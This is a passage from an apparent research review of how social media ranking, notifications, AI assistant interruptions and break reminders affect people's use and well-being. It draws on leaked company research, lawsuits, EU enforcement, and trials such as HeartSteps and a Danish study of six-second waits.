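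Personalisation clearly affects how long people stay, but reordering a personalised feed does not necessarily change this. Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankings, which barely altered how long people stayed.

The 2026 brief suggests a better test than time spent. It calls a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and simply engaging if they would choose to keep it. A trial could apply this test to ranking by asking people today whether they want a personalised feed next week, and how much money it would take to change their minds. Many people paying to switch it off would be much stronger evidence of a problem than a fall in viewing time.

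### What the companies' own documents contain

Companies can run such trials on millions of people, but they seldom publish the results. Outsiders have learned about some of their research from leaks and lawsuits.

The most famous case is Facebook's 2018 switch to ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but find it more valuable. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal described leaked memos in which Facebook's researchers had written that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured. European political parties had told the company that the change pushed them towards attacking opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook replied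 that a ranking change was not the source of partisan divisions, which had been growing for decades before the company existed.

The memos show that staff saw a problem and told their managers. They are weaker evidence of how large the problem was, since the Polish figure is an estimate by people who had a reason to blame the algorithm for their own tone. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a similar pattern among American politicians, who became less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention. This evidence concerns divisive content and doesn't show that the 2018 formula kept people on Facebook against their wishes. Zuckerberg had predicted that they would spend less time there.

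In November 2021 the Journal reported on other leaked research. In Facebook's own surveys, about one user in eight described compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The company answered that problematic use is not the same as addiction. The number also depends heavily on the questions asked. In *Digital Addiction*, 41% of participants reported often or always having at least one sign of the more severe kind of addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. An internal survey like Facebook's shows that the company knew many people were unhappy with their use, but not that its product had caused the problem.

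An internal experiment can come closer to showing a cause. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts that quoted documents about "Project Mercury", a study Meta ran in 2020 with the survey company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The filing alleges that Meta ended the research and withheld the results. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Staff had argued at the time that negative media coverage of the company had influenced the answers.

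That objection is reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. The later academic trial reduced this risk by paying its control group to leave as well, and still found a small benefit. The direction of Meta's result is therefore believable, but nobody can judge its size without the full data. Lawyers also choose what to quote from a very large number of documents, and Meta has accused them of cherry-picking.

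TikTok's reported experiment is more directly related to ranking. In late 2021 the company announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting or sadness. According to Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment*, TikTok left some users without these protections for an experiment and did not tell the public. The test suggests that the company took the risk seriously enough to study it. It doesn't prove bad intentions, because comparing people with and without a protection is the normal way to find out whether it works. TikTok's data on the two groups could also reveal more about ranking and mental health than any study by outsiders has.

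### The American lawsuits

A company's knowledge and intentions matter in court because plaintiffs have to show that it behaved wrongly and that its product did harm. Section 230, a federal law, protects American platforms from most claims over what their users post, so plaintiffs have concentrated on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends.

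Thousands of such suits allege that companies deliberately made their platforms addictive. The first to reach trial was *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, according to Allcott and colleagues' brief. The verdict could still be overturned, because Meta and YouTube have both appealed. ABC News reported Meta's appeal in July (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026) and YouTube's within days (*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

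Even if the verdict survives, it will be a finding about one person's case. A jury decides whether a company's conduct probably harmed a particular plaintiff, and doesn't have to estimate how many other users the same design has harmed. The verdict also doesn't separate the effect of ranking from that of the other features in the case. The larger effect may be financial. $6 million is trivial for either company, but similar awards in thousands of cases would give both a strong reason to change their designs.

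Some lawmakers have regulated how platforms rank content. New York's SAFE for Kids Act prohibits platforms from showing algorithmically curated feeds to people under 18 without parental consent.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, regulates recommender systems more directly than any American federal law. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what they recommend. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user, which is why TikTok introduced its unpersonalised feed. These larger platforms must also assess the "systemic risks" created by their design and algorithms, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) notes that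 recital 83 of the Act includes behavioural addiction among these risks, although a recital only guides how a law is interpreted and doesn't itself impose a duty.

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. It has since announced three preliminary findings about compulsive use or repetitive feeds.

| Date | Service | What the Commission objects to |
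|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll |
| 10 July 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos in the For You feed |

In February the European Commission argued that TikTok puts people into "autopilot mode" by continually "rewarding" them with new videos. It said TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. It doubted that parental controls were enough, because parents need time and skill to set them up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to contest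 them.

The July finding against Meta covered much the same issues, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). The finding is preliminary and does not bind the company, so *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) overstates it by describing it as an order to disable the two features or face a fine of up to $12 billion. As IT-Online explains in TikTok's case, the company may first examine the Commission's files and reply in writing. Only a final decision can lead to a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, the maximum would be about $11 billion if it reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

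The November finding deals most directly with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and that this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission is most worried about minors and vulnerable adults. This claim differs from the one that YouTube leads viewers to extremist politics, because a feed can harm someone through repetition without becoming more extreme. In Pecher and colleagues' audit, the amount of repetition in TikTok's feed varied greatly by topic, so their result for politics may not apply to videos about sadness.

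The Commission's findings concern whether TikTok properly assessed the risk of harm and did enough to reduce it. The Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok has made anyone ill. A platform can fail at both duties before anyone has measured the harm, so a regulator can act on weaker evidence than a scientist would want. For the same reason, a final decision against TikTok would not settle how much harm its ranking does.

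The remedies also extend beyond ranking, to features such as infinite scroll. A TikTok user who switches off personalisation still has an endless feed that plays automatically, so trials of that setting cannot measure the effect of removing infinite scroll. If the Commission does force TikTok to remove it, and TikTok does so in Europe before other regions, researchers could begin to estimate the effect by comparing the two.

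## Choosing the moment: trials of timed suggestions

The European Commission also objected to notifications, which raise the question of when software should interrupt people. Dynamic timing means using an estimate of the user's current state to decide whether to suggest something now, later or not at all. Researchers have tried it in health apps, an e-book service and AI assistants. They have mostly measured whether people accept the suggestions or use the product more, and much less often whether people benefit.

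### The arithmetic of interrupting

The standard rule for timing suggestions dates from 1999, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email the user had open and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

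Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the suggestion. The benefit is what a user who wants it gains from getting it, and the cost is what a user who doesn't want it loses through the interruption. Speaking up is worthwhile when:

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × cost

Rearranging this gives a threshold for *p*:

*p* > cost / (benefit + cost)

Suppose the benefit is 3. If the user is idly sorting email and the harm from an unwanted offer is 1, the program should speak whenever *p* is above 0.25. If the user is concentrating on a report and the harm is 6, the threshold rises to 0.67. A suggestion with an even chance of being welcome should go ahead in the first case but not in the second. If the user is in such a hurry that the benefit of help rises to 12, the threshold during focused work falls to 0.33.

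LookOut could also ask first. A question is less annoying than an unwanted calendar window, but slightly less useful than immediate help. If asking during focused work has a value of 2.5 when the user wants the help and −1 when the user doesn't, the program should stay silent when *p* is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.91, and act without asking when it is above 0.91.

The burden on the user also depends on how the suggestion appears. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Interpretive Proactivity*, note that a user can dismiss a wrong suggestion with little more than a glance, but has to notice, delete and retype a wrong autocorrection. They conclude that how readily a system acts should depend largely on how much trouble its errors cause. Their estimate of a glance fits a note in the margin better than a notification that makes a phone buzz.

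The threshold depends on whose gains and losses go into the formula. Horvitz meant the user's, and LookOut let people set those values or the thresholds themselves. A company might instead count each visit to its app as a gain of 3 and each unwanted interruption as a loss of only 0.1, because few people delete an app over one notification. Its threshold would then be about 3%, and it would send almost every notification.

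### When to wait

The threshold comes from comparing speaking now with never speaking, but a program can also wait. Suppose the user will finish the report in twenty minutes. An interruption will then do less harm (1 instead of 6), but the suggestion will be slightly stale and worth 2 instead of 3. If *p* stays the same in the meantime, the expected values are as follows.

| Probability that the user wants it | Value of speaking now | Value of speaking later | Best choice |
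|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4.2 | −0.4 | Stay silent |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.4 | Wait |
| 95% | 2.55 | 1.85 | Speak now |

The chance of a better moment raises the threshold for interrupting from 67% to 83%. At 80%, waiting is therefore better, even though the suggestion passes the original test.

Horvitz recorded how long people looked at a message before opening the calendar, and found that the delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off. He designed LookOut to wait about that long before making its offer, and it could also learn an individual user's habits. This worked because it is fairly easy to predict when someone will have finished with an email, while most software has to rely on weaker evidence.

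### What a system can tell about its user

Receptivity is how ready a person is to notice and use a suggestion at a given moment. Nobody can observe it directly, so systems infer it from other signals.

Physical activity is the most accessible signal of whether the moment is right. *Please, Not Now* (Dali Betzalel, Shapira and Rokach, 2015) describes a model that learned from phone data to tell good moments for a recommendation from bad ones. A phone can usually detect whether its owner is driving, but someone who is free to look at a message may not welcome it. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that receptivity also depends on what a message contains, who sent it and how the person has responded before.

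Breaks between tasks are more informative. Studies cited in *Designing for the Moment* (Hassanzadeh, Haag and colleagues, 2026) found that interruptions disturb people less at these points. But breaks are hard to recognise. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* that a writer who stops typing may be concentrating, stuck or rereading the last paragraph. Only a writer who is stuck is likely to want help.

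A service can also easily record what someone has done in the current session. This record shows what the person is choosing at the moment, but not why. Someone who has watched ten videos in a row may be absorbed or may be unable to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same ambiguity in session lengths.

Mood is the least reliable signal. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025), a review of 207 papers, lists detecting emotions and moods in real time among the field's main problems. Sensors give only limited help. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) measured people's skin conductance and tracked their mouse movements while they answered quiz questions. Even after the system was calibrated to each person, its estimates of whether they needed help matched their own judgement only 61% of the time.

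Errors of this size matter because the rule depends on *p*. If a program interrupts focused work because it estimates *p* at 95% when the true figure is 50%, the formula predicts an average benefit to the user of 2.55 units, but the interruption does 1.5 units of harm on average. A program with poor evidence should therefore delay or withhold suggestions more often than the formula implies.

### Similar books or different ones

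A system can also use a person's state to decide what to suggest. Shi, Liu and colleagues tested this in a large randomised experiment on a leading e-book platform (*Ephemeral State-Dependent Recommendation for Digital Content*, 2025). They classified readers as currently fixed on one genre or "foraging" across several. One scheme matched suggestions to the reader's state, offering similar books to fixed readers and varied books to foragers. A mismatched scheme did the reverse.

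Recommendations that considered the reader's state did better than those that ignored it. The matched scheme was best overall and raised annual revenue by 7.3%, but readers with broad or changeable tastes responded better to the mismatched scheme. Perhaps someone who reads widely and is on a third crime novel in a row is about to want something else. A reader who buys only crime novels would look the same to the system that week, so it needs to know a person's long-term habits to interpret the current session.

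Higher revenue means that people bought more, which is good for the platform but only indirect evidence of whether readers benefited. The recommendations also increased consumption of books the system had not recommended, so they did not simply take sales from the rest of the catalogue. Neither result establishes whether people enjoyed or finished the extra books.

### Randomising every prompt

Health researchers can measure the effect of a well-timed prompt more directly, using a micro-randomised trial. Each time the app could send a prompt, they randomise whether it does, whereas in an ordinary trial they randomise only once whether each person gets the treatment. They then compare what the same people do when they get a prompt and when they don't.

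The best-known example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking and takes account of location, weather and recent activity. Klasnja and colleagues reported a trial in 2019 in which 44 adults used it for six weeks. Up to five times a day, at times the users had chosen, the app randomly sent either a suggestion or nothing, so the trial included up to 9,240 randomisations. On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the 253 that people otherwise took in the next half hour, a 14% increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Suggestions to take a walk increased steps by 24%, but suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

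A suggestion added 167 steps, or 66%, at the start of the study, but the effect declined steeply over the six weeks. At the average effect for the whole study, five suggestions a day would add about 175 steps, roughly two minutes of walking. Steps are closer to a real benefit than taps on a notification, though someone prompted to walk in the afternoon may skip a walk later that day.

The fading could come from boredom with the messages or from growing irritation at them, and it is hard to tell which from a micro-randomised trial. If Monday's prompts annoy someone, that person is still annoyed on Tuesday whether or not the app sends anything, so the annoyance affects both sides of the comparison. The design measures the effect of one more prompt on a person who already receives them, so finding out whether the whole programme helps requires a separate group that gets no prompts.

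*Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) reports a trial of prompts for coping with stress in which acceptance also fell in every group over four weeks. Response rates varied widely, with six participants responding to more than 75% of the prompts and six to less than 25%.

Better timing can get more responses. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (2020) compared randomly timed health messages with messages timed by two models, one fixed and one that kept learning from each user. People were more receptive when the fixed model set the timing. Among those who had received at least five messages of each kind, the rate of prompt responses was over 40% higher with the fixed model than with random timing. That comparison favours people who stayed active in the study, and because of a software fault, only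 61 participants received any messages from the learning model. The study also measured replies to the app, which may not lead to healthier behaviour.

Suggestions can achieve high acceptance without carefully chosen timing. Hassanzadeh and colleagues sent 22 volunteers simple one-minute tasks over WhatsApp for two weeks, without using any sensors, and participants reported completing 82.5% of them. Tasks failed for different reasons. Exercise needed space, food advice had to arrive before the person chose what to eat, and mental well-being exercises needed spare attention. A moment can therefore suit one suggestion and not another, which is a problem for any system that reduces receptivity to a single score.

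*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) analyses a toothbrushing trial in which an app timed its prompts by when users said they normally brushed. The 69 participants received 3,319 prompts and brushed their teeth in 1,808 of the corresponding time windows. But the prompts often came after the brushing, and the average participant's share of late prompts was 47%. A late prompt burdens the user with no possible benefit. Users' descriptions of their routines were a poor guide to timing in this trial, and the researchers want to replace them with a system that learns when each person actually brushes.

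### Assistants that speak unasked

AI assistants can now offer help in the middle of almost any task, which has revived interest in Horvitz's problem. The trial by Liu, Karoui and colleagues is among the few to measure whether well-timed help improves people's performance. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions in blocks of twenty. When the system classified someone as overloaded, it offered to have a language model explain part of the question.

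The system offered help when its estimate of overload passed a threshold, which it adjusted after every question. If it had not offered help and the person got the answer wrong, it lowered the threshold by four points so that it would offer help sooner. If the person declined help and got the answer right, it raised the threshold by four points. Other outcomes led to smaller changes. In another block the system changed the threshold at random, and in a third it reversed the rules. The order of the blocks varied from person to person.

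| How the threshold changed | Average offers per 20 questions | Average acceptance rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the person's needs | 14.0 | 68% | 62% |
| At random | 11.2 | 44% | 55% |
| In reverse | 11.5 | 39% | 51% |

The 21% improvement in accuracy described in the abstract is a rise of 21 percentage points, from 41% in a calibration block that everyone did first to 62%. The comparison with random changes isolates the effect of timing better. It showed a gain of seven points, or between one and two extra correct answers out of twenty.

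Even that gain may not be due to timing alone. People accepted about ten explanations per block under the adaptive rules and about seven under the random ones, so they may have done better because they had more help. A stricter test would give everyone the same number of offers and vary only when they came. Some participants also began to wait for the assistant and felt frustrated when it didn't appear. The trial did not test how well participants did without it afterwards. Explaining the questions could also spoil the result of a survey meant to find out what people know.

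The same paper makes a much stronger claim about timing, which the study it cites, *ComPeer* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), does not support. It states that this study of a chatbot followed 18 users for two weeks and found that timing accounted for 40% of the variance in whether people accepted suggestions. It adds that people were three times more likely to accept identical suggestions at suitable moments. *ComPeer* had 24 participants and reports neither figure. It also did not send identical suggestions at different times, which would be the way to obtain those figures. The 40% in the work on health prompts is an increase in the response rate, so it does not support the claim either.

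The ComPeer study tested a chatbot that offered support to stressed university students in China. For a week, half the students used a version that started conversations, and the other half used one that only replied. The first group had nearly twice as many conversations, about 20 per person compared with 11. Stress fell from 24.5 to 19.8 on a 40-point scale in the first group and from 23.5 to 17.2 in the second, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Students in the first group reported growing relief over the week, but their sense that the chatbot was helping them out of difficulties declined. Judged only by the number of conversations, the version that started them would have looked like a clear success.

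ComPeer's timing rules also had a flaw. The chatbot waited three hours after a student ignored a message, but when a busy student replied to ask for fewer messages, it counted that as a response and kept sending them. X's ranking similarly counted angry replies as engagement.

Other recent studies mostly measure whether people like an assistant's timing. Xuan and colleagues trained an assistant on conversations with 1,000 simulated people, then let it adapt to each real user's feedback. The 34 people who tested it preferred its personalised responses and reported more satisfaction and trust as it adapted. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) examines group chats, where participants tended to agree that an AI should speak when someone had asked a direct question, such as the price of a bus fare. It covers only a single interruption, so it can't show how people feel about repeated ones. It also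 suggests that an assistant could wait to see how the conversation develops and then attach its comment to the earlier message, which would make a short delay matter less.

Students seem to care more about whether help fits their needs than about whether they asked for it. According to *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), they were more willing to accept an AI tutor's interventions if they thought the tutor could adapt to their progress, and less willing if they found it annoying. Their concerns about autonomy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for these views.

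The best moment for a suggestion is sometimes after a person has thought about the problem. Wang and Kuang describe an earlier experiment in which people who looked for design faults in recordings of software tests strongly preferred to see an AI's suggestions after forming their own view. Earlier suggestions might have saved them more effort, but could also have replaced some of their own thinking.

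Zhang and colleagues let 16 writers choose when assistants should interrupt, for instance when a paragraph made a claim without evidence. Over a week the writers often ignored the suggestions to keep their flow, even though they had set the conditions in advance. The suggestions bothered them less when they appeared as small visual cues and did not tell the writer what to do. An unused suggestion is hard to interpret here, because it may have come at a bad time, or the writer may have considered it and rightly left the text alone.

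### Sending fewer notifications

Small trials of this kind can't show what happens when an app interrupts people for a year. Platforms can measure this by sending different numbers of notifications to very large groups. Facebook made such a comparison and found that more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. In 2022 the company's data scientists wrote that sending only a few notifications had increased both satisfaction and use of the app.

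A simple model with invented figures shows how the result can change with time. Suppose one group gets six notifications a day and opens 10% of them, while another gets the best two and opens 20%. The first group makes 0.6 visits per person per day and the second 0.4, so sending six looks better in a two-week test. Suppose also that 10% of the people who still get six turn notifications off each month, compared with 2% of those who get two. After five months the groups are making about the same number of visits, and after a year the second is making nearly twice as many. Over the whole year the two policies bring in the same total, so even a manager with an annual target would have no reason to prefer sending two.

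Horvitz's rule can account for this if the harm of an interruption includes its effect on later ones. That effect harms the company through lost future visits. It may harm the user more, because someone who turns off an app's notifications to escape its recommendations may also miss a message from a friend.

The long test corrects a company's mistake about its own interests, and users also benefit from getting fewer notifications. But it still measures success by visits. If a notification brought people back every evening to a feed they wished they hadn't opened, and never annoyed them enough to turn it off, a year-long test would count it as a success.

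## When a feed should pause: a model of breaks and tests of reminders

Most large platforms can remind people to take a break, though users usually have to switch the reminder on. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) argue that suggesting breaks can make commercial sense even for a company whose ranking is meant to keep people watching, because people who stop before they tire of a feed may use it more in the long run. They built a model to work out who should get breaks and how often.

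### Interest as a resource that runs down

The model uses the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists developed for predators and prey. Foxes multiply while there are plenty of rabbits, eat too many of them and then starve, which lets the rabbits recover. In this version a person's use of the feed is the predator, and their interest in it is the prey.

Each time the person asks for something to look at, the system either recommends an item or suggests a break. The model follows the rate of these requests, λ, and the person's interest, *z*, which lies between 0 and 1:

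dλ/d*t* = −αλ + β*z*λ(1 − *p*)

d*z*/d*t* = γ*z*(1 − *z*) − δ*z*λ(1 − *p*)

- *p* is the share of requests that the system answers with a break.
- α is how fast use fades when the feed offers nothing.
- β is the pull of good recommendations, which works only as far as the person is still interested.
- γ is how fast interest recovers.
- δ is how fast the recommended items wear interest down.

A break stops recommendations from drawing the user in and from wearing down their interest, so usage dips while interest recovers. Without breaks, usage and interest rise and fall in cycles that gradually shrink. Usage drops only some time after interest has become low, so a system that waits for the drop will suggest a break too late.

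Both quantities eventually settle where neither is changing:

*z*\* = α / (β(1 − *p*))

λ\* = γ(1 − *z*\*) / (δ(1 − *p*))

Suppose α is 0.05, β is 0.2, γ is 0.02 and δ is 0.001, with time in days. (The first two values are invented, and the others come from the paper's simulations.)

| Requests answered with a break | Interest | Requests per day | Items shown per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 15 | 15 |
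| 25% | 0.33 | 17.8 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 20 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

If the system starts answering half of this person's requests with a break, use falls at first, because an interest of 0.25 is too low to sustain it. But interest now wears down only half as fast, so it climbs. Once interest passes 0.5, use grows again and settles at 20 requests a day instead of 15. With too many breaks, even full interest can't keep the person coming back.

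The share of breaks that produces the most requests is:

*p*\* = 1 − 2α/β

This applies only when β is more than twice α, meaning that the feed attracts the person strongly. If the pull is weaker, the best number of breaks is zero, and if β is below α the person will drift away whatever the system does.

Saig and Rosenfeld count every request as engagement, including those answered with a break. In the table, the best schedule raises requests by a third but cuts the number of items shown by a third. Their equations imply that more breaks always mean fewer items shown in the long run. A company that earns money from each item shown would have no reason to suggest breaks unless it also valued the extra requests.

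### Learning who needs a break

A company can't observe α or β, so it has to estimate them by experiment. It gives small groups of users different shares of breaks and trains a program to predict how often any user would make requests under each share. It then fits the model's curve to those predictions and finds the curve's peak.

Suppose the program predicts that someone will make 15 requests a day with no breaks and 17.8 with breaks a quarter of the time. Only one curve of this form passes through both points, and it peaks at 50%. If the model is right and the predictions are perfect, two points are always enough to find the peak.

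This means recommending a schedule that nobody has tried. The paper's experiments tested shares of 5%, 10% and 15%, and results became much more variable for users whom the method gave breaks more than 30% of the time. Testing larger shares makes the curve easier to fit but gives some users more breaks than suit them.

The experiments used about a million real film ratings from MovieLens, but simulated when each user came back, using a step-by-step version of the model's own equations. On 1,000 users whom the program had not been trained on, the method raised engagement by 6.0% over a feed with no breaks. It also did 5.7% better than a "safety switch", which imposed a break whenever recent use passed a threshold, even though the better threshold was chosen in hindsight. A slightly lower threshold did worse than no breaks.

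The method beat a stronger alternative, choosing the best of the tested shares for each user, by 2.1%. It came within 0.8% of a version given the parameters behind each user's behaviour. Results were similar with comic book ratings from the website Goodreads. In simulations of users who never tired of the feed, the method correctly gave them no breaks.

These results show that the method can recover a pattern of fatigue from limited data. They are not evidence that real people tire and recover in this way, and Saig and Rosenfeld say that establishing this needs further work. The model also leaves out friends, the day of the week and changes in what the feed offers.

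### Whose interest a break serves

Saig and Rosenfeld assume "a tight connection between long-term engagement and user well-being". Their equations contain no separate measure of well-being, so whatever is best for engagement counts as best for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues' model does include what the user could have been doing instead.

The assumption matters most for people who want to use a feed less. The person in the table makes more requests under the best schedule, which counts as a success even if they were hoping to give up the app. If a different schedule helped them quit, the method would reject it.

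The paper itself warns that a company could use a schedule of breaks to build addictive habits, for example by varying rewards over time to exploit psychological weaknesses. It calls for companies to be open about breaks and to check whether they help. That check would need a measure other than engagement, because people might return after a break whether it refreshed them or left them craving more.

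### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

Tests with real people have mostly measured whether participants use an app less. *Can't Stop* (2026) lists four main types of phone-level tool: usage timers, prompts to think about what one is doing, break reminders, and blockers. Platforms build similar tools into their apps. The results depend partly on whether the user asked for the tool and chose the limit.

TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for its teenage users, after which a prompt appears. The company's internal figures became public in October 2024 because redactions in Kentucky's lawsuit against it failed (Louisville Public Media, 2024). According to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or 1.4%. If they had all stopped at the prompt, the average would have been at most 60 minutes.

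The complaint says TikTok judged the tool by three other measures, the first being whether press coverage of it increased public trust in TikTok. It also alleges that the company planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. These are a state's summaries of documents in a case it wants to win, but the figures came from TikTok's own experiment.

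The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026) describes a New York lawsuit alleging that TikTok ran secret "ghost" and "placebo" experiments on thousands of young people who had tried to turn on a safety feature. This allegation is harder to assess, but if it is true, TikTok may have good evidence of how much the feature reduces use.

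### Six seconds at the door

A much larger effect appeared in a trial with 269 Danish teenagers aged 13 to 17, described in the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025). The participants installed an app called one sec, which recorded their social media use for two weeks and then began to interrupt them when they opened a social media app. Each person was in one of three groups for the next four weeks:

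- **Reflection:** at every fifth opening, the app asked why they wanted to go in and how they were feeling.
- **Planning:** at every opening, they chose how long to stay, up to 45 minutes. When the time ran out, they could leave, or do a small task such as tracing a pattern and set a new limit.
- **Waiting:** at every opening, they had to wait six seconds and then confirm that they still wanted to go in.

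Planning cut daily use by 31% and waiting cut it by 36%, while reflection had a negligible effect. For someone who spends three hours a day on social media, either reduction would save about an hour. An academic paper on the same trial, *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, gives slightly larger reductions of 33.8% and 38.0%.

The waiting group opened the apps 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time. Participants turned back 28% of the time after the six seconds were up, when there was no longer a wait to avoid. In the planning group, participants reached their own limit in only about a tenth of sessions and stopped there 43.5% of the time, so most of the effect probably came from the interruption at the start.

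The trial had no group without any intervention, so the percentages compare people with their own first two weeks. The reflection group is a passable control, since a change of season or the novelty of being in a study should have affected it too. A bigger limitation is that the app recorded only phone use, and only in apps that participants had linked to it, so some of them may have spent the hour on a laptop or in an app they had not linked.

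Other research on one sec suggests why the questions failed. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* tested the app's features separately in an online experiment with 500 people. The option to back out reduced the number of videos people watched the most, and a delay also reduced it, but a message asking them to deliberate did not. The paper also reports that after six weeks the app had cut how often people actually opened their chosen apps by 57%. Judging by the Danish trial, time spent in those apps probably fell less, because people stay longer when they do open them.

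Both studies are evidence against the hope that a pause will bring people back more often. Users of one sec tried to open their apps 37% less after six weeks than in the first week, and the Danish teenagers' attempts also fell. Saig and Rosenfeld's model is consistent with this if the interruptions were too frequent, and it concerns breaks suggested during use, whereas one sec intervenes when people open an app. Even so, a company following their method would have rejected the wait.

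### Limits that people set and limits they are given

People often ignore a limit that someone else has chosen. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four studies that tested this. In the first three, psychologists asked young adults who averaged nearly three hours a day on social media to cut down, generally to 30 minutes. Of the 346 who provided later data, only 10% managed it for even one week out of three. In the fourth study, with 229 young adults, the researchers raised the limit to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders. More than half of those given the limit did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and their use did not fall significantly more than the control group's.

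Teenagers in Britain had similar trouble with short limits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) reports on interviews with families before and after a month of restrictions. Teenagers complied least with a limit of 15 minutes per app, which often interrupted conversations. Families found a curfew from 9pm to 7am easier to enforce, though many teenagers used the apps earlier or later instead. The study relied on people's own accounts, and some families switched to a different restriction, so it can't establish how much any restriction reduced use.

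Limits work better when people choose them. In the American experiment by Allcott and colleagues, described earlier, self-chosen limits cut use by 16%. But users have to find the setting first, and platforms don't always make that easy. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers using the controls on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, found that setting different limits for weekdays and weekends took more effort than turning on a basic limit. Each platform also gave its controls different names, which made it harder for the teenagers to apply what they had learned on one platform to another.

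| Tool | Who chose the limit or prompt | Users | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt after 60 minutes | TikTok | Teenagers | −1.4% |
| Questions at every fifth opening | Researchers | Danish teenagers | Negligible |
| 60-minute daily limit with reminders | Researchers | Young adults | Not significant |
| Daily limit for each app | User | American adults | −16% |
| Time limit at each opening | User | Danish teenagers | −31% |
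| Six-second wait at each opening | Researchers | Danish teenagers | −36% |

These figures are not strictly comparable. The Danish and American participants had volunteered to install an app that would interfere with their phones, while TikTok's prompt reached teenagers who had not asked for it. A six-second wait imposed on everyone might achieve less than 36%, or people might find a way round it. The wait also shows that a tool can work without users choosing the limit themselves. It came at every opening and was hard to ignore, whereas TikTok's prompt came only after an hour.

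Using social media less did not make people noticeably happier in most of these trials. The Danish teenagers reported no change in well-being or in satisfaction with social media, although those in the waiting group felt slightly less strongly that they were overusing it. In the planning and waiting groups, the gap between last use at night and first use in the morning grew by about 15 minutes, so these teenagers may have slept more. The four studies of young adults found no benefit either, but so few participants kept to the limits that the studies were unlikely to detect one.

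In a German trial, 35 people received full-screen reminders when they passed limits they had set, and another 35 did not. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes* found no significant difference in how the two groups' well-being, mood or stress changed. The researchers had aimed for 108 participants, according to *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*. Even 108 would have been far too few to detect a benefit as small as the one Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook.

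*Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) reports a trial in which a one-hour daily limit made young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety less lonely. People who are already distressed may have more to gain from cutting down, or more reason to keep to a limit.

The Danish authority's results suggest that a platform could reduce use substantially with a simple change that barely lowers users' satisfaction. Both the planning tool and the six-second wait cut use by more than 30%. A company paid by advertisers has an obvious reason not to make such a change. According to Kentucky, TikTok would have reconsidered its prompt if it had cut use by 10%.

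## Is it ethical to time suggestions to a person's state?

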